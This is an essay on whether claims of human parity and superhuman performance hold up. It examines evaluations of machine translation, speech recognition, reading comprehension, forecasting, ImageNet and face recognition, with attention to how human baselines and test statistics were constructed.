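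The sentences came from the 2017 test set of WMT, an annual conference that runs the field's main translation competition. Bilingual crowd workers saw one Chinese sentence and one English translation, and rated how accurately the translation conveyed the meaning on a slider from 0 to 100. The researchers included deliberately damaged translations to catch careless workers. They ran the evaluation three times on one sample of sentences and once on each of three others. The table gives the combined results of the three runs on the first sample. The standardised score adjusts for some workers rating more generously than others.

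| Translation | Average score | Standardised score |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's top-scoring system | 69.0 | 0.237 |
| New human translation, made from scratch | 68.5 | 0.220 |
| Google Translate output corrected by people | 67.3 | 0.141 |
| Best system at WMT 2017 | 62.3 | −0.094 |
| WMT's own human translation | 62.1 | −0.115 |
| Google Translate, October 2017 | 54.1 | −0.468 |

Microsoft's system was level with the new human translation and significantly better than WMT's official one. The team had ordered the new translation because the official one was known to contain errors, which was a fair and cautious decision. If it had used only the official translation, it could have announced that machines had overtaken people. "Human parity" here therefore meant parity with one supplier's translation of one set of articles.

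### Why "no significant difference" is not equality

A significance test measures the evidence against the assumption that two things are equal. A non-significant result may mean that they are equal, or that the study was too small or too noisy to tell them apart. Suppose judges who have a preference would choose the human translation 55% of the time. A study with 100 such judgements would miss this difference about 87% of the time, and each miss would count as parity under the 2018 definition. With 1,000 judgements, the figure falls to about 12%. A study is therefore more likely to find parity under this definition if it is small or its judges are inattentive.

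To show that two things are equal for practical purposes, researchers need an *equivalence test*. They decide in advance on the largest difference δ that would not matter, and claim equivalence only if the whole confidence interval for the true difference Δ lies inside that margin:

$$-\delta < \Delta_{\text{low}} \quad\text{and}\quad \Delta_{\text{high}} < \delta$$

Microsoft's data would have done fairly well on such a test. With at least 1,827 ratings per translation, the difference in standardised scores between the system and the new human translation was 0.017, with a 95% interval of very roughly −0.05 to 0.08. This interval treats the ratings as independent, which they were not, since several workers rated each sentence. For comparison, the gap between Microsoft's system and Google Translate was about 0.7. This is reasonable evidence that these crowd workers gave the machine and the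 human translator nearly the same scores, though it is less clear that their scores measured translation quality.

### Professional judges and whole documents

Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018), in *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*, changed how people judged the same machine and human translations. They showed professional translators, who had an average of 13.7 years of experience, both translations side by side and asked which was better. Some items were single sentences in random order and others were whole news articles. One group saw the Chinese source and judged *adequacy*, how well the translation expressed the source's meaning. Another group saw only the English and judged *fluency*.

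| What the judges compared | Preferred the machine | Tie | Preferred the human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adequacy, single sentences | 49.5% | 9.1% | 41.4% |
| Adequacy, whole documents | 37.0% | 11.0% | 52.0% |

On single sentences, the judges chose the human translation in 86 of the 189 cases where they had a preference, or 45.5%, and the result was not significant (p = 0.244). The 95% interval runs from about 38% to 53%, so the data are consistent with anything from a clear preference for the machine to a slight one for the human. On documents, the judges chose the human translation in 104 of 178 cases, or 58.4%, and the result was significant (p < 0.05). The increase between the two is about two and a half standard errors, again treating the ratings as independent, so it is unlikely to be chance.

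Some translation mistakes are visible only when sentences are read together. One article in the test set was about a Hong Kong festival that the human translator called the "Ullam Cultural Festival". The machine called it the "Ullambana Cultural Festival" in one sentence and the "Python Cultural Festival" in the next. Someone who sees only the second sentence, without the Chinese, has no reason to suspect that the name is wrong. The machine also translated each sentence separately, whereas the human translator could read the whole article, so judging isolated sentences hid a human advantage.

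The judges significantly preferred the fluency of the human translation for both sentences and documents. Microsoft's slider question was only about meaning, so its evaluation would have missed much of this difference.

Läubli, Castilho and colleagues (2020), in *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human–Machine Parity in Language Translation*, tested two further choices, the first of which was the judges' expertise. Two professional translators and three language technology researchers ranked translations of 299 sentences, with the neighbouring source sentences visible. The professionals ranked the human translation significantly above Microsoft's system, while the researchers' rankings showed no significant difference between the two translations. The researchers made more of the comparisons (2,088 of 3,873), so a smaller sample doesn't explain why they showed no significant difference.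 They also agreed with each other less than the professionals did. Still, with only two professionals and three researchers, the comparison can't establish much about experts in general.

The second choice was the source text. Only half of the "Chinese" test sentences were originally written in Chinese. WMT took the other half from English articles, which translators put into Chinese, so the systems were translating them back into English. Translated text tends to be simpler and more uniform than original text. In this test set, the originally Chinese half had a vocabulary about 13% more varied for the same amount of text. The five judges significantly preferred the human translation on sentences that were originally Chinese. On sentences that were originally English, they ranked the machine slightly higher, but not significantly. Half of the test therefore measured a different and probably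 easier task than the intended one.

The human translation also did better in a count of errors in 150 sentences. A bilingual researcher who didn't know which translation was which found at least one error in 81 sentences of the human translation and 118 of the machine translation. The machine translation had more wrong words, more mistakes in names and many more problems with word order.

The researchers also ordered a second human translation from a different company, which had a native English speaker revise it. The reviser made it read well but dropped content, and 69 of the 150 sentences had missing words, compared with 56 in the machine translation and 37 in the first human translation. Raters judging adequacy did not score this second translation significantly higher than the machine's, even for whole documents, so the machine had reached "parity" in accuracy with only one of the two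 professional translations.

The 2020 paper ends with five recommendations:

- Use professional translators as judges.
- Evaluate documents, not sentences.
- Judge fluency as well as adequacy.
- Don't edit the human translations heavily for fluency.
- Use texts originally written in the source language.

WMT had already adopted the second and fifth recommendations in 2019. In 2018, an English to Czech system had significantly outscored the human translation, though the organisers warned against calling this parity. In 2019, with original texts and document context, the human translation was significantly better than the same system. Together with the Chinese results, this is strong evidence that the parity found in 2018 depended on how people had judged the translations. It doesn't show that Microsoft's team misapplied its own definition, and Läubli and colleagues said as much.

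### Translation in 2025 and 2026

Since then, machines have improved enough to beat human translations under the stricter procedure. *Findings of the WMT24 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2024) reports that the human translation was in the top group for 7 of 11 language pairs. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports the same for 6 of 15. The language pairs changed between the two years, so this is only a rough trend.

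The 2025 organisers used texts originally written in the source language, chose harder documents where they had enough material, and let the judges see each passage in context. For most pairs, judges marked each error as minor or major and then scored the passage from 0 to 100. The human translation came first on its own for five pairs and shared first place for one, English to Korean. For the other nine, at least one system was significantly better. The table shows eight of the fifteen pairs.

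| Language pair | Human translation | Best system | Significantly better |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to Icelandic | 87.5 | 77.6 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | Human |
| English to Estonian | 83.1 | 78.8 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | Human |
| English to Japanese | 89.2 | 85.8 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | Human |
| English to Egyptian Arabic | 78.5 | 77.0 (GPT-4.1) | Human |
| English to Czech | 84.5 | 88.7 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | Machine |
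| English to Chinese | 82.1 | 88.4 (Algharb) | Machine |
| Czech to German | 82.8 | 90.7 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | Machine |
| English to Russian | 70.5 | 83.4 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | Machine |

These results are much better evidence than the 2018 ones, partly because they rest on significant differences in the machine's favour, while the 2018 results rested on a failure to find a significant difference. They still have weaknesses. Depending on the language, the judges ranged from professional translators to students and paid crowd workers. Kocmi and colleagues list only one annotator each for English to Czech and Czech to German. For English to Chinese, the 39 annotators' scores on a shared set of passages correlated at only 0.23.

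The human translations also varied in quality because different agencies produced them. The English-to-Russian one had the lowest average score when two language models graded the human translations, so the machine's 13-point lead may partly reflect a poor human translation. For Maasai, a language of Kenya and Tanzania, Gemini 2.5 Pro significantly outscored the human translation by 9.8 to 9.6 out of 100, but both translations were close to unusable by the judges' scores.

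A translation researcher re-marked 40 English-to-Serbian documents and again found Gemini 2.5 Pro clearly better than the human translation, which supports the main finding. But the researcher also marked exceptionally idiomatic passages, which made up about 4.2% of the words in the human translation and 3.5% in Gemini's. Such passages don't raise a score based on counting errors. That may matter most for fiction, which surprisingly got the highest scores of any kind of text.

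The released data from the 2026 evaluation cover 102,060 annotated items and 48 systems, according to a later analysis in *In the Blind* (2026), a paper on building reference translations. Despite its size, the evaluation can't update the comparison with people, because WMT (2026) encouraged translators to correct machine output instead of starting from scratch and planned no human translation at all for many language pairs. WMT's instructions for a related task say that any reference translations will be machine output that people have corrected or that software has selected and reviewed. One such automatically selected set was included in the evaluation as a competing system, under the name PseudoRef.

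The 2025 results are the latest direct comparison at WMT, and the systems evaluated are more than a year old. The results support the claim that the best systems beat ordinary commissioned translations of general texts in many language pairs and lose to them in others. They don't cover legal contracts or published novels, where several people may revise a translation before anyone relies on it.

### Conversational speech

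Speech recognition has an answer key, so nobody has to judge quality, but people still have to produce the human score. The usual measure is the *word error rate*. If a transcript has S wrong words, D missing words and I extra words, and the reference transcript has N words, then

$$\text{WER} = \frac{S + D + I}{N}$$

Xiong, Droppo and colleagues (2016), in *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition*, tested Microsoft's system on two sets of recorded telephone calls. In Switchboard, strangers discuss an assigned topic, and in CallHome, friends and relatives talk about whatever they like. To get a human score, the team added the recordings to the normal workload of Microsoft's professional transcribers. One person transcribed each call and a second corrected the transcript. The transcribers had an error rate of 5.9% on Switchboard and 11.3% on CallHome. The system had error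 rates of 5.8% and 11.0%, and the team declared parity.

A few months later, Saon, Kurata and colleagues at IBM (2017) measured human error rates again in *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines*. Three transcribers with good records worked independently on the same recordings, and a fourth, senior transcriber checked the results. The best of the three had error rates of 5.1% on Switchboard and 6.8% on CallHome. IBM's system had error rates of 5.5% and 10.3%, which were worse than this new human baseline but would have beaten Microsoft's.

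| | Switchboard | CallHome |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's human baseline | 5.9% | 11.3% |
| Microsoft's system, 2016 | 5.8% | 11.0% |
| IBM's human baseline | 5.1% | 6.8% |
| IBM's system, 2017 | 5.5% | 10.3% |

Both human scores are valid, but they measure different things. Microsoft measured professionals on an ordinary working day, which is the right comparison for a company deciding whether to replace that service. IBM took the best score from a few selected transcribers whose work was given extra checking, which is closer to what people can do when they take care. The difference matters most for CallHome, where Microsoft's transcribers made over 50% more errors than IBM's best.

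In August 2017, Microsoft announced a system with a 5.1% error rate on Switchboard, which matched IBM's stricter human baseline, so the Switchboard part of the parity claim soon held against either baseline. Tüske, Saon and Kingsbury (2021), in *On the Limit of English Conversational Speech Recognition*, reached 5.0% on Switchboard with 300 hours of training speech, but the same system had a 10.0% error rate on the harder CallHome test.

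Matching human accuracy on these calls is also weak evidence of how well a system transcribes other speakers. In *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition*, Koenecke, Nam and colleagues (2020) tested commercial systems from five companies, including Microsoft and IBM, on interviews with Black and white Americans. The average word error rate was 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. These rates aren't comparable with 5.1%, because the interviews were harder to transcribe than the telephone calls, but the gap between the groups is a failure of external validity that a single parity figure would hide.

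### Reading comprehension on SQuAD

SQuAD (Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) has more than 100,000 questions that crowd workers wrote about Wikipedia passages. The answer to each question is a stretch of text in the passage. Its two metrics are *exact match*, the share of answers identical to one of the reference answers, and *F1*, which gives partial credit for overlapping words.

In January 2018, systems from Alibaba and Microsoft scored 82.4% and 82.7% on exact match, passing the leaderboard's human score of 82.3%, and news outlets reported that machines could now read better than people. People were still ahead on F1, with 91.2% against about 88.6% and 88.5%.

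How Rajpurkar and colleagues produced the human score helps explain the difference. Several crowd workers answered each test question, and the researchers scored the second worker's answer against the others. Most human "errors" were disagreements about where an answer begins and ends, such as "monsoon trough" against "movement of the monsoon trough". A system trained on thousands of such answers can learn where workers usually stop, but a person who understood the passage perfectly might stop elsewhere and lose exact-match points.

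Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, had already found evidence that high scores on SQuAD didn't require much comprehension. They ended each passage with an added sentence that resembled the question but was about something else, so the right answer stayed the same. For a question about the quarterback in one Super Bowl, for example, the added sentence described a different quarterback in an invented "Champ Bowl". The average F1 of 16 published models fell from 75% to 36%. People's scores fell too, from 92.6% to 79.5%, partly because the test counted the worst result over several added sentences. The models' much larger drop shows that they depended heavily on matching words, one of the shortcuts that the original test items allowed.

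Later systems did pass people on the original test. In October 2018, BERT reached an F1 of 93.2%, two points above the human score. By then, a second version of SQuAD had added over 50,000 questions that the passage doesn't answer, so systems also had to recognise when to give no answer. A strong system that scored 86% on the first version scored 66% on the second, where people scored 89.5%. Systems passed that human score in 2019, and the best reached about 93% by 2021. The January 2018 headline was therefore wrong about reading and premature even about the benchmark, but within a year systems did outperform people at answering questions of this kind from a short passage.

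### How researchers produce human baselines

Tedeschi, Bos and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*, examined how such human scores came about in SQuAD and in SuperGLUE, a set of language understanding tasks on which systems passed the human average of 89.8 in early 2021. They found that the comparisons were often unequal because systems answered every test item, while people had often answered only a small sample. Many papers said little about who the people were, how much they were paid or what motivated them to be careful. Some reference answers were wrong, and a system trained on similar data can learn to reproduce those mistakes.

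One SuperGLUE task is to decide whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Its human score of 80% came from people who each labelled 100 items without a dictionary, although the correct answers came largely from dictionaries and similar resources written by lexicographers and other experts. A system that scores above 80% agrees with those resources more often than these people did, but that doesn't show it understands words better than a lexicographer does.

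For some other tasks, the human score was a majority vote among five crowd workers. A vote can be much more accurate than any of the voters. If five people are each right 80% of the time and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right 94% of the time:

$$\sum_{k=3}^{5}\binom{5}{k}(0.8)^k(0.2)^{5-k} \approx 0.94$$

Real people share some mistakes, so the actual gain is smaller. But a system that scored 87% would be "superhuman" compared with the individuals in this example and "below human" compared with the group. An average over tasks that mixes the two kinds of baseline is therefore hard to interpret.

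Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025), in *Recommendations and Reporting Checklist for Rigorous & Transparent Human Baselines in Model Evaluations*, reviewed 115 human baselines and found shortcomings in how researchers design and report them. Drawing largely on survey research and psychology, they recommend that researchers first say which population the baseline represents, such as the general public or practising specialists, and recruit enough people from it. People and systems should face the same items under comparable conditions, including instructions, tools and time. Researchers should report uncertainty as well as averages, and describe the participants, their training and their pay.

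Good baselines of this kind are expensive, and Wei and colleagues accept that not every study can afford one. A small baseline may still be useful if the claim is equally modest. Researchers who tested 12 nurses can reasonably say that the system scored higher than those 12, but not that it outperforms nurses in general. Identical conditions aren't always fair. Letting only the model use a search engine makes the comparison unequal, but so does giving the person and the model ten seconds each.

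### Forecasting in 2026

Forecasting avoids some of these problems because neither people nor systems can have seen the answers in advance, and later events determine which forecasts were right. Yet two comparisons in 2026, both run by the forecasting platform Metaculus, gave different impressions of how machines compare with people.

The first is the Metaculus Cup, a contest open to people and machines. *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (Agence France-Presse, 2026) reports that AI systems took the top two places in September 2026, the first time an AI had won. The second pitted a team of ten professional forecasters against a team of the ten best bots on questions from May to August 2026. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie.

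The contest ranks individual entrants, so first and second place mean that two systems did better than every person who entered, on that season's questions. The ranking doesn't show how the average system compares with the average person. The human entrants were also volunteers, who may have spent very different amounts of time on the contest, and winning against many entrants takes some luck.

The team comparison pools the forecasts on each side, which usually helps because individual errors partly cancel out. Ten professionals together are therefore harder to beat than any one of them, and probably harder than the best volunteer. The bots also benefit from pooling, and from having been selected as the ten best. So a machine can win the contest even though a team of machines only draws with the professionals.

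How close is 0.26 points? Metaculus compares two forecasts by the probabilities that each gave to what actually happened:

$$\text{score difference} = 100 \times \ln\frac{p_{\text{professionals}}}{p_{\text{bots}}}$$

An average lead of 0.26 points means that the professionals typically gave the actual outcome about 0.3% more probability than the bots did, in relative terms (for example, 60.2% instead of 60%). In spring 2025 the lead was about 20 points, or 22% more probability. As in translation, a tie doesn't prove equality, and a few surprising events can move the average a lot. But the gap was similarly small in spring 2026, and two seasons with almost no difference are better evidence of near-equality than one non-significant result.

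## What did superhuman scores in image and face recognition show?

The best-known claim that computers had overtaken people at a visual task relies on a human baseline that came largely from one person. *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) reported a neural network with an error rate of 4.94% on ImageNet, below the published human rate of 5.1%. The researchers believed that no machine had beaten people on this test before. A recent textbook, *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), still calls scores of this kind "super-human", though it credits a later network.

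Kaiming He and colleagues themselves cautioned that the result held for this dataset and did not mean that machines generally saw better than people. They wrote that machines still made obvious mistakes on everyday objects that no person would make.

### One label and five guesses

The ImageNet challenge was a yearly contest that began in 2010. Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014), in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, describe its main task. Entrants trained their systems on about 1.28 million photographs, and the organisers scored them on another 100,000 whose labels they kept secret. Each photograph has exactly one correct label out of 1,000 classes, and 120 of those classes are breeds of dog. A system may make five guesses per photograph. If *C*<sub>i</sub> is the label of photograph *i* and *c*<sub>i1</sub>, …, *c*<sub>i5</sub> are the guesses, the *top-5 error*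 is the share of photographs for which every guess is wrong:

$$e = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \min_{j=1,\dots,5} \mathbf{1}[c_{ij} \neq C_i]$$

The winning error rate fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 16.4% in 2012, when the neural network AlexNet won, and to 2.25% in 2017. The organisers then retired the contest's classification track.

The organisers described the goal as estimating the content of photographs, so that people could search and annotate them automatically. The task they measured is narrower because of how they labelled the photographs. They searched the web for the name of each class, then asked paid online workers whether each photograph contained such an object. As *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020) points out, the workers only confirmed or rejected one proposed label. A photograph from a search for "desk" therefore has the label "desk", even if it also shows a laptop,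 a keyboard and a mouse, which are ImageNet classes too.

Russakovsky and colleagues checked 1,500 ImageNet test photographs and found only five wrong labels. The dataset would therefore do very well on what Schlangen calls verification, but a photograph can have more than one correct label.

The five guesses were meant to make up for this, and they partly do. They also make some hard distinctions trivial. ImageNet has five classes of turtle, so a system that recognises a turtle can name all five and be certain to score. The scoring can also be too strict. In an example from Freiesleben and Zezulka, a photograph is labelled "miniature schnauzer". The guesses "miniature schnauzer, tiger, pirate, shovel, fan" score full marks, while "standard schnauzer, giant schnauzer, mailbox, street sign, Irish terrier" score nothing, although all five are reasonable for a picture of a dog sitting in a street.

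### The person behind the 5.1%

To get a human score, Russakovsky and colleagues used a labelling page written by co-author Andrej Karpathy. It showed a photograph beside a list of all 1,000 classes, with 13 example pictures for each, and the annotator picked five classes. Untrained people found this extremely hard, mostly because they didn't know which classes existed, so the researchers relied on two annotators who had practised, one on 500 photographs and the other on 100. Both worked at about one photograph a minute.

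| Human baseline | Photographs | Human error | Error of GoogLeNet, the 2014 winner, on the same photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| First annotator | 1,500 | 5.1% | 6.8% |
| Second annotator | 258 | 12.0% | 5.8% |
| Counted as right if either annotator was | 204 | 2.4% | 4.9% |

The first row is the published human figure. If the researchers had used the second annotator's score instead, machines would already have been "superhuman" in 2014. The third row favours people because it allows the two annotators ten guesses between them, but it suggests that two careful annotators make different mistakes and could do better together. AI Impacts notes in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* that nobody labels ImageNet as a hobby or a profession, so we don't know what a really talented and practised person would score.

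The margin was also tiny, since the difference between 5.1% and 4.94% amounts to two or three of the 1,500 photographs. With a sample that size, the 95% confidence interval around 5.1% runs from about 4.0% to 6.2%. Later networks did better. ResNet won the 2015 contest with an error rate of 3.57%, so machines soon passed this annotator by a margin too large to be due to chance.

The mistakes show more clearly which abilities the models had surpassed the annotator in. About 37% of the annotator's errors were failures to tell similar species or breeds apart, and another 24% came from not realising that the correct class was on the list. GoogLeNet rarely confused breeds. It typically made errors on small or thin objects, such as an ant on a stem, and on filtered photos, drawings and plush toys. The annotator made no errors with small objects or drawings. The score therefore combined abilities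 that nearly everyone has with one that few people have, telling similar species or breeds apart, which counted for a lot because the list included so many dog breeds.

### What happened when people checked the labels again

Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet*, spent a year on a better comparison of humans and models. Three of them first reviewed the 182,597 different predictions that 72 models had made on about 40,000 photographs and marked each as correct or incorrect. They wrote a 400-page guide to the classes and asked a dog-show judge with 20 years' experience about the hardest breeds. Of the original ImageNet photographs, 18.2% had more than one correct label.

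They then measured *multi-label accuracy*, which gives a system one guess and accepts any correct label. Most models scored higher than with one guess and one accepted label, by a median of 8.9 points. But they scored a median of 7.4 points lower than with five guesses, the metric on which machines had overtaken people.

Five of the researchers trained for the full task and labelled 2,000 photographs over 28 days. All five did better than the models of early 2015, by 3 to 9 points, and only the newest models of 2020 matched the best of the five people. On the 590 classes that are objects, not animals, the best person got more than 99% right and the best model 95%.

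The people who took the test had also built the answer key, and three of the five had already seen the photographs, which could have helped them. Those three took a six-month break before the test, and the best score came from one of the other two, so memory is an unlikely explanation. All five had co-written the paper and had a strong reason to be careful, so their scores show what motivated people can do after long practice, and an ordinary person would score far lower.

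*Are we done with ImageNet?* (Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues, 2020) approached the same problem with more photographs and less work by experts. Models proposed labels for the 50,000 photographs of the public validation set, and five people rated each proposal. The ratings were then combined using a statistical method that estimates each rater's reliability. For animals, where the raters were often unsure, the original label counted as a sixth opinion. This produced 57,553 labels for 46,837 photographs. The remaining 3,163, or 6.3%, had no label the raters could agree on, and Beyer and colleagues discarded them.

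By 2020 the best models' predictions matched these new labels better than the original ImageNet labels did. Freiesleben and Zezulka note that the models ranked in much the same order under the new labels, but the gaps between them shrank. Some of the late progress on ImageNet therefore probably came from models getting better at predicting which of several correct labels the benchmark's makers had chosen.

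Two years later, *When does dough become a bagel?* (2022) reviewed every remaining mistake of a few top models, which by then had multi-label accuracy above 97%. Nearly half of the supposed mistakes were correct answers that earlier reviewers had missed, so the models were more accurate than their scores indicated. But about 40% of the supposed mistakes were errors that a person would see at once.

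### A rebuilt test set

*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) tested models on ImageNetV2, a rebuilt ImageNet test set with new photographs. The models lost 11 to 14 points of accuracy but kept their order, which relabelling the old photographs doesn't explain. If researchers had been overfitting the old test set for years, the newest models should have lost the most. They tended to lose a little less, so Recht and colleagues concluded that the new photographs were slightly harder.

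*Leveraging Human-Machine Interactions for Computer Vision Dataset Quality Enhancement* (2024) found that nearly 48% of the new photographs had two or more valid labels. *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking* (2024) attributes a substantial part of the drop in accuracy to such photographs, since a model gets no credit for naming a correct object other than the one in the label.

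The way the new set was matched to the old one may explain more of the gap. The matching relied on the share of workers who agreed with each photograph's label, which is a noisy measure when there are few workers. When a pool contains many poor photographs, some get high agreement by luck, so a set chosen this way is harder than its agreement scores indicate. Correcting for this reduces the average gap from 11.7 points to 3.6, give or take 1.5.

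But these explanations have to fit with how people did on the same photographs. Half of the 2,000 photographs that Shankar and colleagues labelled came from the new set:

| Multi-label accuracy | Original ImageNet | Rebuilt set |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 84.2% | 75.7% |
| AdvProp | 93.6% | 88.3% |
| FixRes (trained on a billion extra images) | 95.5% | 89.6% |
| Person A | 91.9% | 91.1% |
| Person B | 94.7% | 93.9% |
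| Person C | 96.2% | 96.7% |
| Person D | 95.7% | 94.8% |
| Person E | 97.3% | 96.5% |

Multi-label scoring gives credit for any correct object, but the models still lost 5 to 8 points, while no person lost more than one. Each figure has a margin of error of one to three points, so small differences mean little, but the overall pattern is hard to attribute to chance. If the new photographs were simply more confusing, people should have lost accuracy too. Accidental differences in labeling and matching probably explain some of the original drop, and the rest is probably a real weakness of the models.

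The table also shows that the models' ranking against people changed with the new photographs, even though their order relative to each other was stable. On the original photographs, FixRes beat two of the five people and was about level with a third. On the new ones, it scored below all five.

### Rankings as a defence of benchmarks

The computer scientist Moritz Hardt uses the stable ranking of models to defend benchmarking as a whole. In an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, he accepts the usual criticisms of benchmarks and calls them "the mistake that made machine learning". Researchers were supposed to lock test sets away but put them on the internet instead, and the field still made progress. Hardt argues that this happened because rankings carry over from one dataset to another, even though accuracy figures don't, and researchers need only a ranking to decide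 which method to build on. He makes this case at length in his book, *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025).

A simple model shows how a test can get every score wrong and still rank correctly. Suppose that a fraction ε of the labels in a test with *K* classes is replaced at random. A system with true accuracy *a* will then score

$$s = (1-\varepsilon)\,a + \frac{\varepsilon}{K}$$

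The expected score rises with true accuracy, *a*, so the systems stay in the same order. With 1,000 classes and 40% random labels, a system that is 90% accurate scores about 54%, and one that is 85% accurate scores about 51%. Neither score is a useful measure of how well the system classifies images. The better system still scores higher, although the smaller gap takes more test items to detect. This argument assumes that the label errors are unrelated to the systems. If one system has learned the patterns in the faulty labels, the order can change.

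In *ImageNot*, Salaudeen and Hardt (2024) built a dataset the same size as ImageNet, with 1,000 classes of 1,000 pictures each, but made almost everything else different. They excluded every ImageNet class and chose arbitrary new ones. They used a language model, not human labellers, to pick pictures from a huge web collection by comparing captions with dictionary definitions. They then trained six well-known designs, from AlexNet (2012) to ConvNeXt (2022), on the dataset from scratch, with the same tuning budget for each.

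The best design got only about 50% right, compared with about 85% on ImageNet, partly because the labels were so noisy. But the six designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet, and each improved on its predecessors by about as much. A random ordering would match with probability 1 in 720, though the match is less surprising than that suggests because these were landmark designs with large gaps between them. The result is weaker evidence on whether a half-point lead on ImageNet would carry over.

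Kornblith, Shlens and Le (2019), in *Do Better ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, tested a more practical kind of transfer by applying 16 networks trained on ImageNet to 12 other image datasets. ImageNet accuracy correlated with accuracy on the new datasets at 0.99 when they kept the networks' learned features fixed, and at 0.96 when they trained the networks further. When they trained the networks from scratch on the new data, the correlation was only 0.55, though it was 0.86 for the larger datasets. ImageNet accuracy therefore strongly predicted how useful an ImageNet-trained network would be on other datasets, but was a weaker guide to the quality of the network's design.

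Improvements after 2014 in models designed for ImageNet brought little or no progress on four of six datasets that people had collected for practical purposes, such as identifying leaf diseases or animals in camera-trap photographs.

In *Compass and certificate*, Koyejo distinguishes two uses of a score that critics and defenders tend to confuse. A developer needs a compass, which only has to point in the right direction, and a wrong reading wastes a training run. A regulator or hospital needs a certificate that a system is good enough, and other people bear the consequences if it isn't. A ranking can serve as a compass but not as a certificate, because every ranking has a winner, even when the winner is right half the time, as on ImageNot.

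Stable rankings don't support a claim that a task is solved, because that claim is about the level of performance. The evidence for stable rankings also doesn't extend to claims that machines have beaten people, even though those claims rank one score above another. It comes from comparing machines that learned from the same data, and people learned to see in a different way. Shankar and colleagues ran the one direct test of whether people's place in the ranking is stable, and found that it wasn't.

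### Why language models strain the defence

Everyone who entered the ImageNet challenge trained on the same photographs or had to declare any others they used. But language models learn from whatever their developers collect, and developers differ in how much material resembling the test they include. Hardt compares this to students who have prepared unequally for an exam. A weaker student who prepared more may come first, so even the ranking can be wrong. This can happen without cheating or leaked test questions. Training on many multiple-choice questions will help a model on MMLU, a popular set of 14,042 such questions, even if none of the training questions appear in the test.

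Hardt's proposed remedy is to train every model further on the same task-specific data just before the test. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt tried this in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (2025). Newer models had seemed to perform better than older ones for the same amount of computing power, but giving all the models this extra training removed most of that advantage. The method needs access that developers don't always give to outsiders. It also measures how models perform after further training, while a buyer may want to know how a model performs as sold.

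A second difficulty is that when a benchmark orders models by their average rank across tasks, adding weak models can change which model leads. Suppose that model A beats model B on two tasks and comes second to it on a third. A has the better average rank, 1.33 to 1.67. Now add two weak models that come last on the first two tasks but land between B and A on the third. A drops to fourth on that task and its average rank becomes 2, so B leads overall, though neither A nor B has changed. Hardt reports that adding weak models to popular multi-task benchmarks can reorder the top contenders in this way. Rankings based on average scores avoid this problem, but they depend on how one makes scores from different tasks comparable.

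Faulty scoring can also change how models rank. Stanford University (2025) describes a benchmark whose scorer rejected "5 dollars" and "$5.00" because the answer key had "$5". After researchers corrected faults in one benchmark, DeepSeek-R1 moved from third lowest to second place. Unlike the random labels in the formula above, strict scoring penalises some models more than others because they format their answers differently.

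Hardt's last worry is who can mark the answers once models know more than the people testing them. Models can judge each other, but they favour their own answers. Statisticians can correct for this with a small number of human judgements, but when the model being tested is at least as good as the judge, even the best correction saves at most half of the human labels. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), an interview with Hardt, reports his view that current benchmarks are broken but fixable. The ranking defence is strong for the ImageNet years, but people who use it for today's language models must show that it still holds.

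### Labeled Faces in the Wild

Face recognition systems also reached superhuman scores at about the same time, on a much smaller test. Labeled Faces in the Wild, which Gary Huang and colleagues released in 2007, contains 13,233 news photographs of 5,749 people, many of them politicians, athletes and actors. In the standard test, a system has to decide whether each of 6,000 pairs of photographs shows the same person, and guessing gets half of them right.

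The human baseline came from *Attribute and Simile Classifiers for Face Verification* (Kumar, Berg and colleagues, 2009), in which online workers got 99.20% of pairs right with the original photographs and 97.53% with pictures cropped closely around the face. When the researchers covered the face, leaving only the surroundings, the workers still got 94.27%. Hair, clothing and background were evidently enough for most pairs, so the test measured much more than the ability to compare faces.

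Facebook's DeepFace scored 97.35% in 2014, just below the human score on cropped faces, and its developers called the result close to human level. Within months, Lu and Tang announced that their GaussianFace system had surpassed people with a score of 98.52%. Google's FaceNet reached 99.63% in 2015, above the human score even on uncropped photographs. Soon the leading systems differed by only a few pairs out of 6,000, so the benchmark could no longer rank them either.

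The step from pairs to real use is large. At a passport gate, a system compares one face with one photograph. Police searching a database compare one face with millions. If *f* is the chance of a false match in a single comparison and the comparisons are independent, the chance of at least one false match among *N* people is

$$1-(1-f)^N$$

The test has only 3,000 pairs of different people, so a system that made no mistakes on them could still have a false match rate of up to about 0.1%, using the usual 95% confidence limit. At that rate, a search of 1,000 people would produce at least one false match 63% of the time. To keep that chance near 1% when searching a database of 12 million, a system would need a false match rate of about one in a billion, which no test with 6,000 pairs can measure.

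*The MegaFace Benchmark* (Kemelmacher-Shlizerman, Seitz and colleagues, 2016) showed directly that face recognition becomes less accurate as the number of strangers in the search grows. Algorithms that found the right person more than 95% of the time among ten strangers did so between 35% and 75% of the time among a million.

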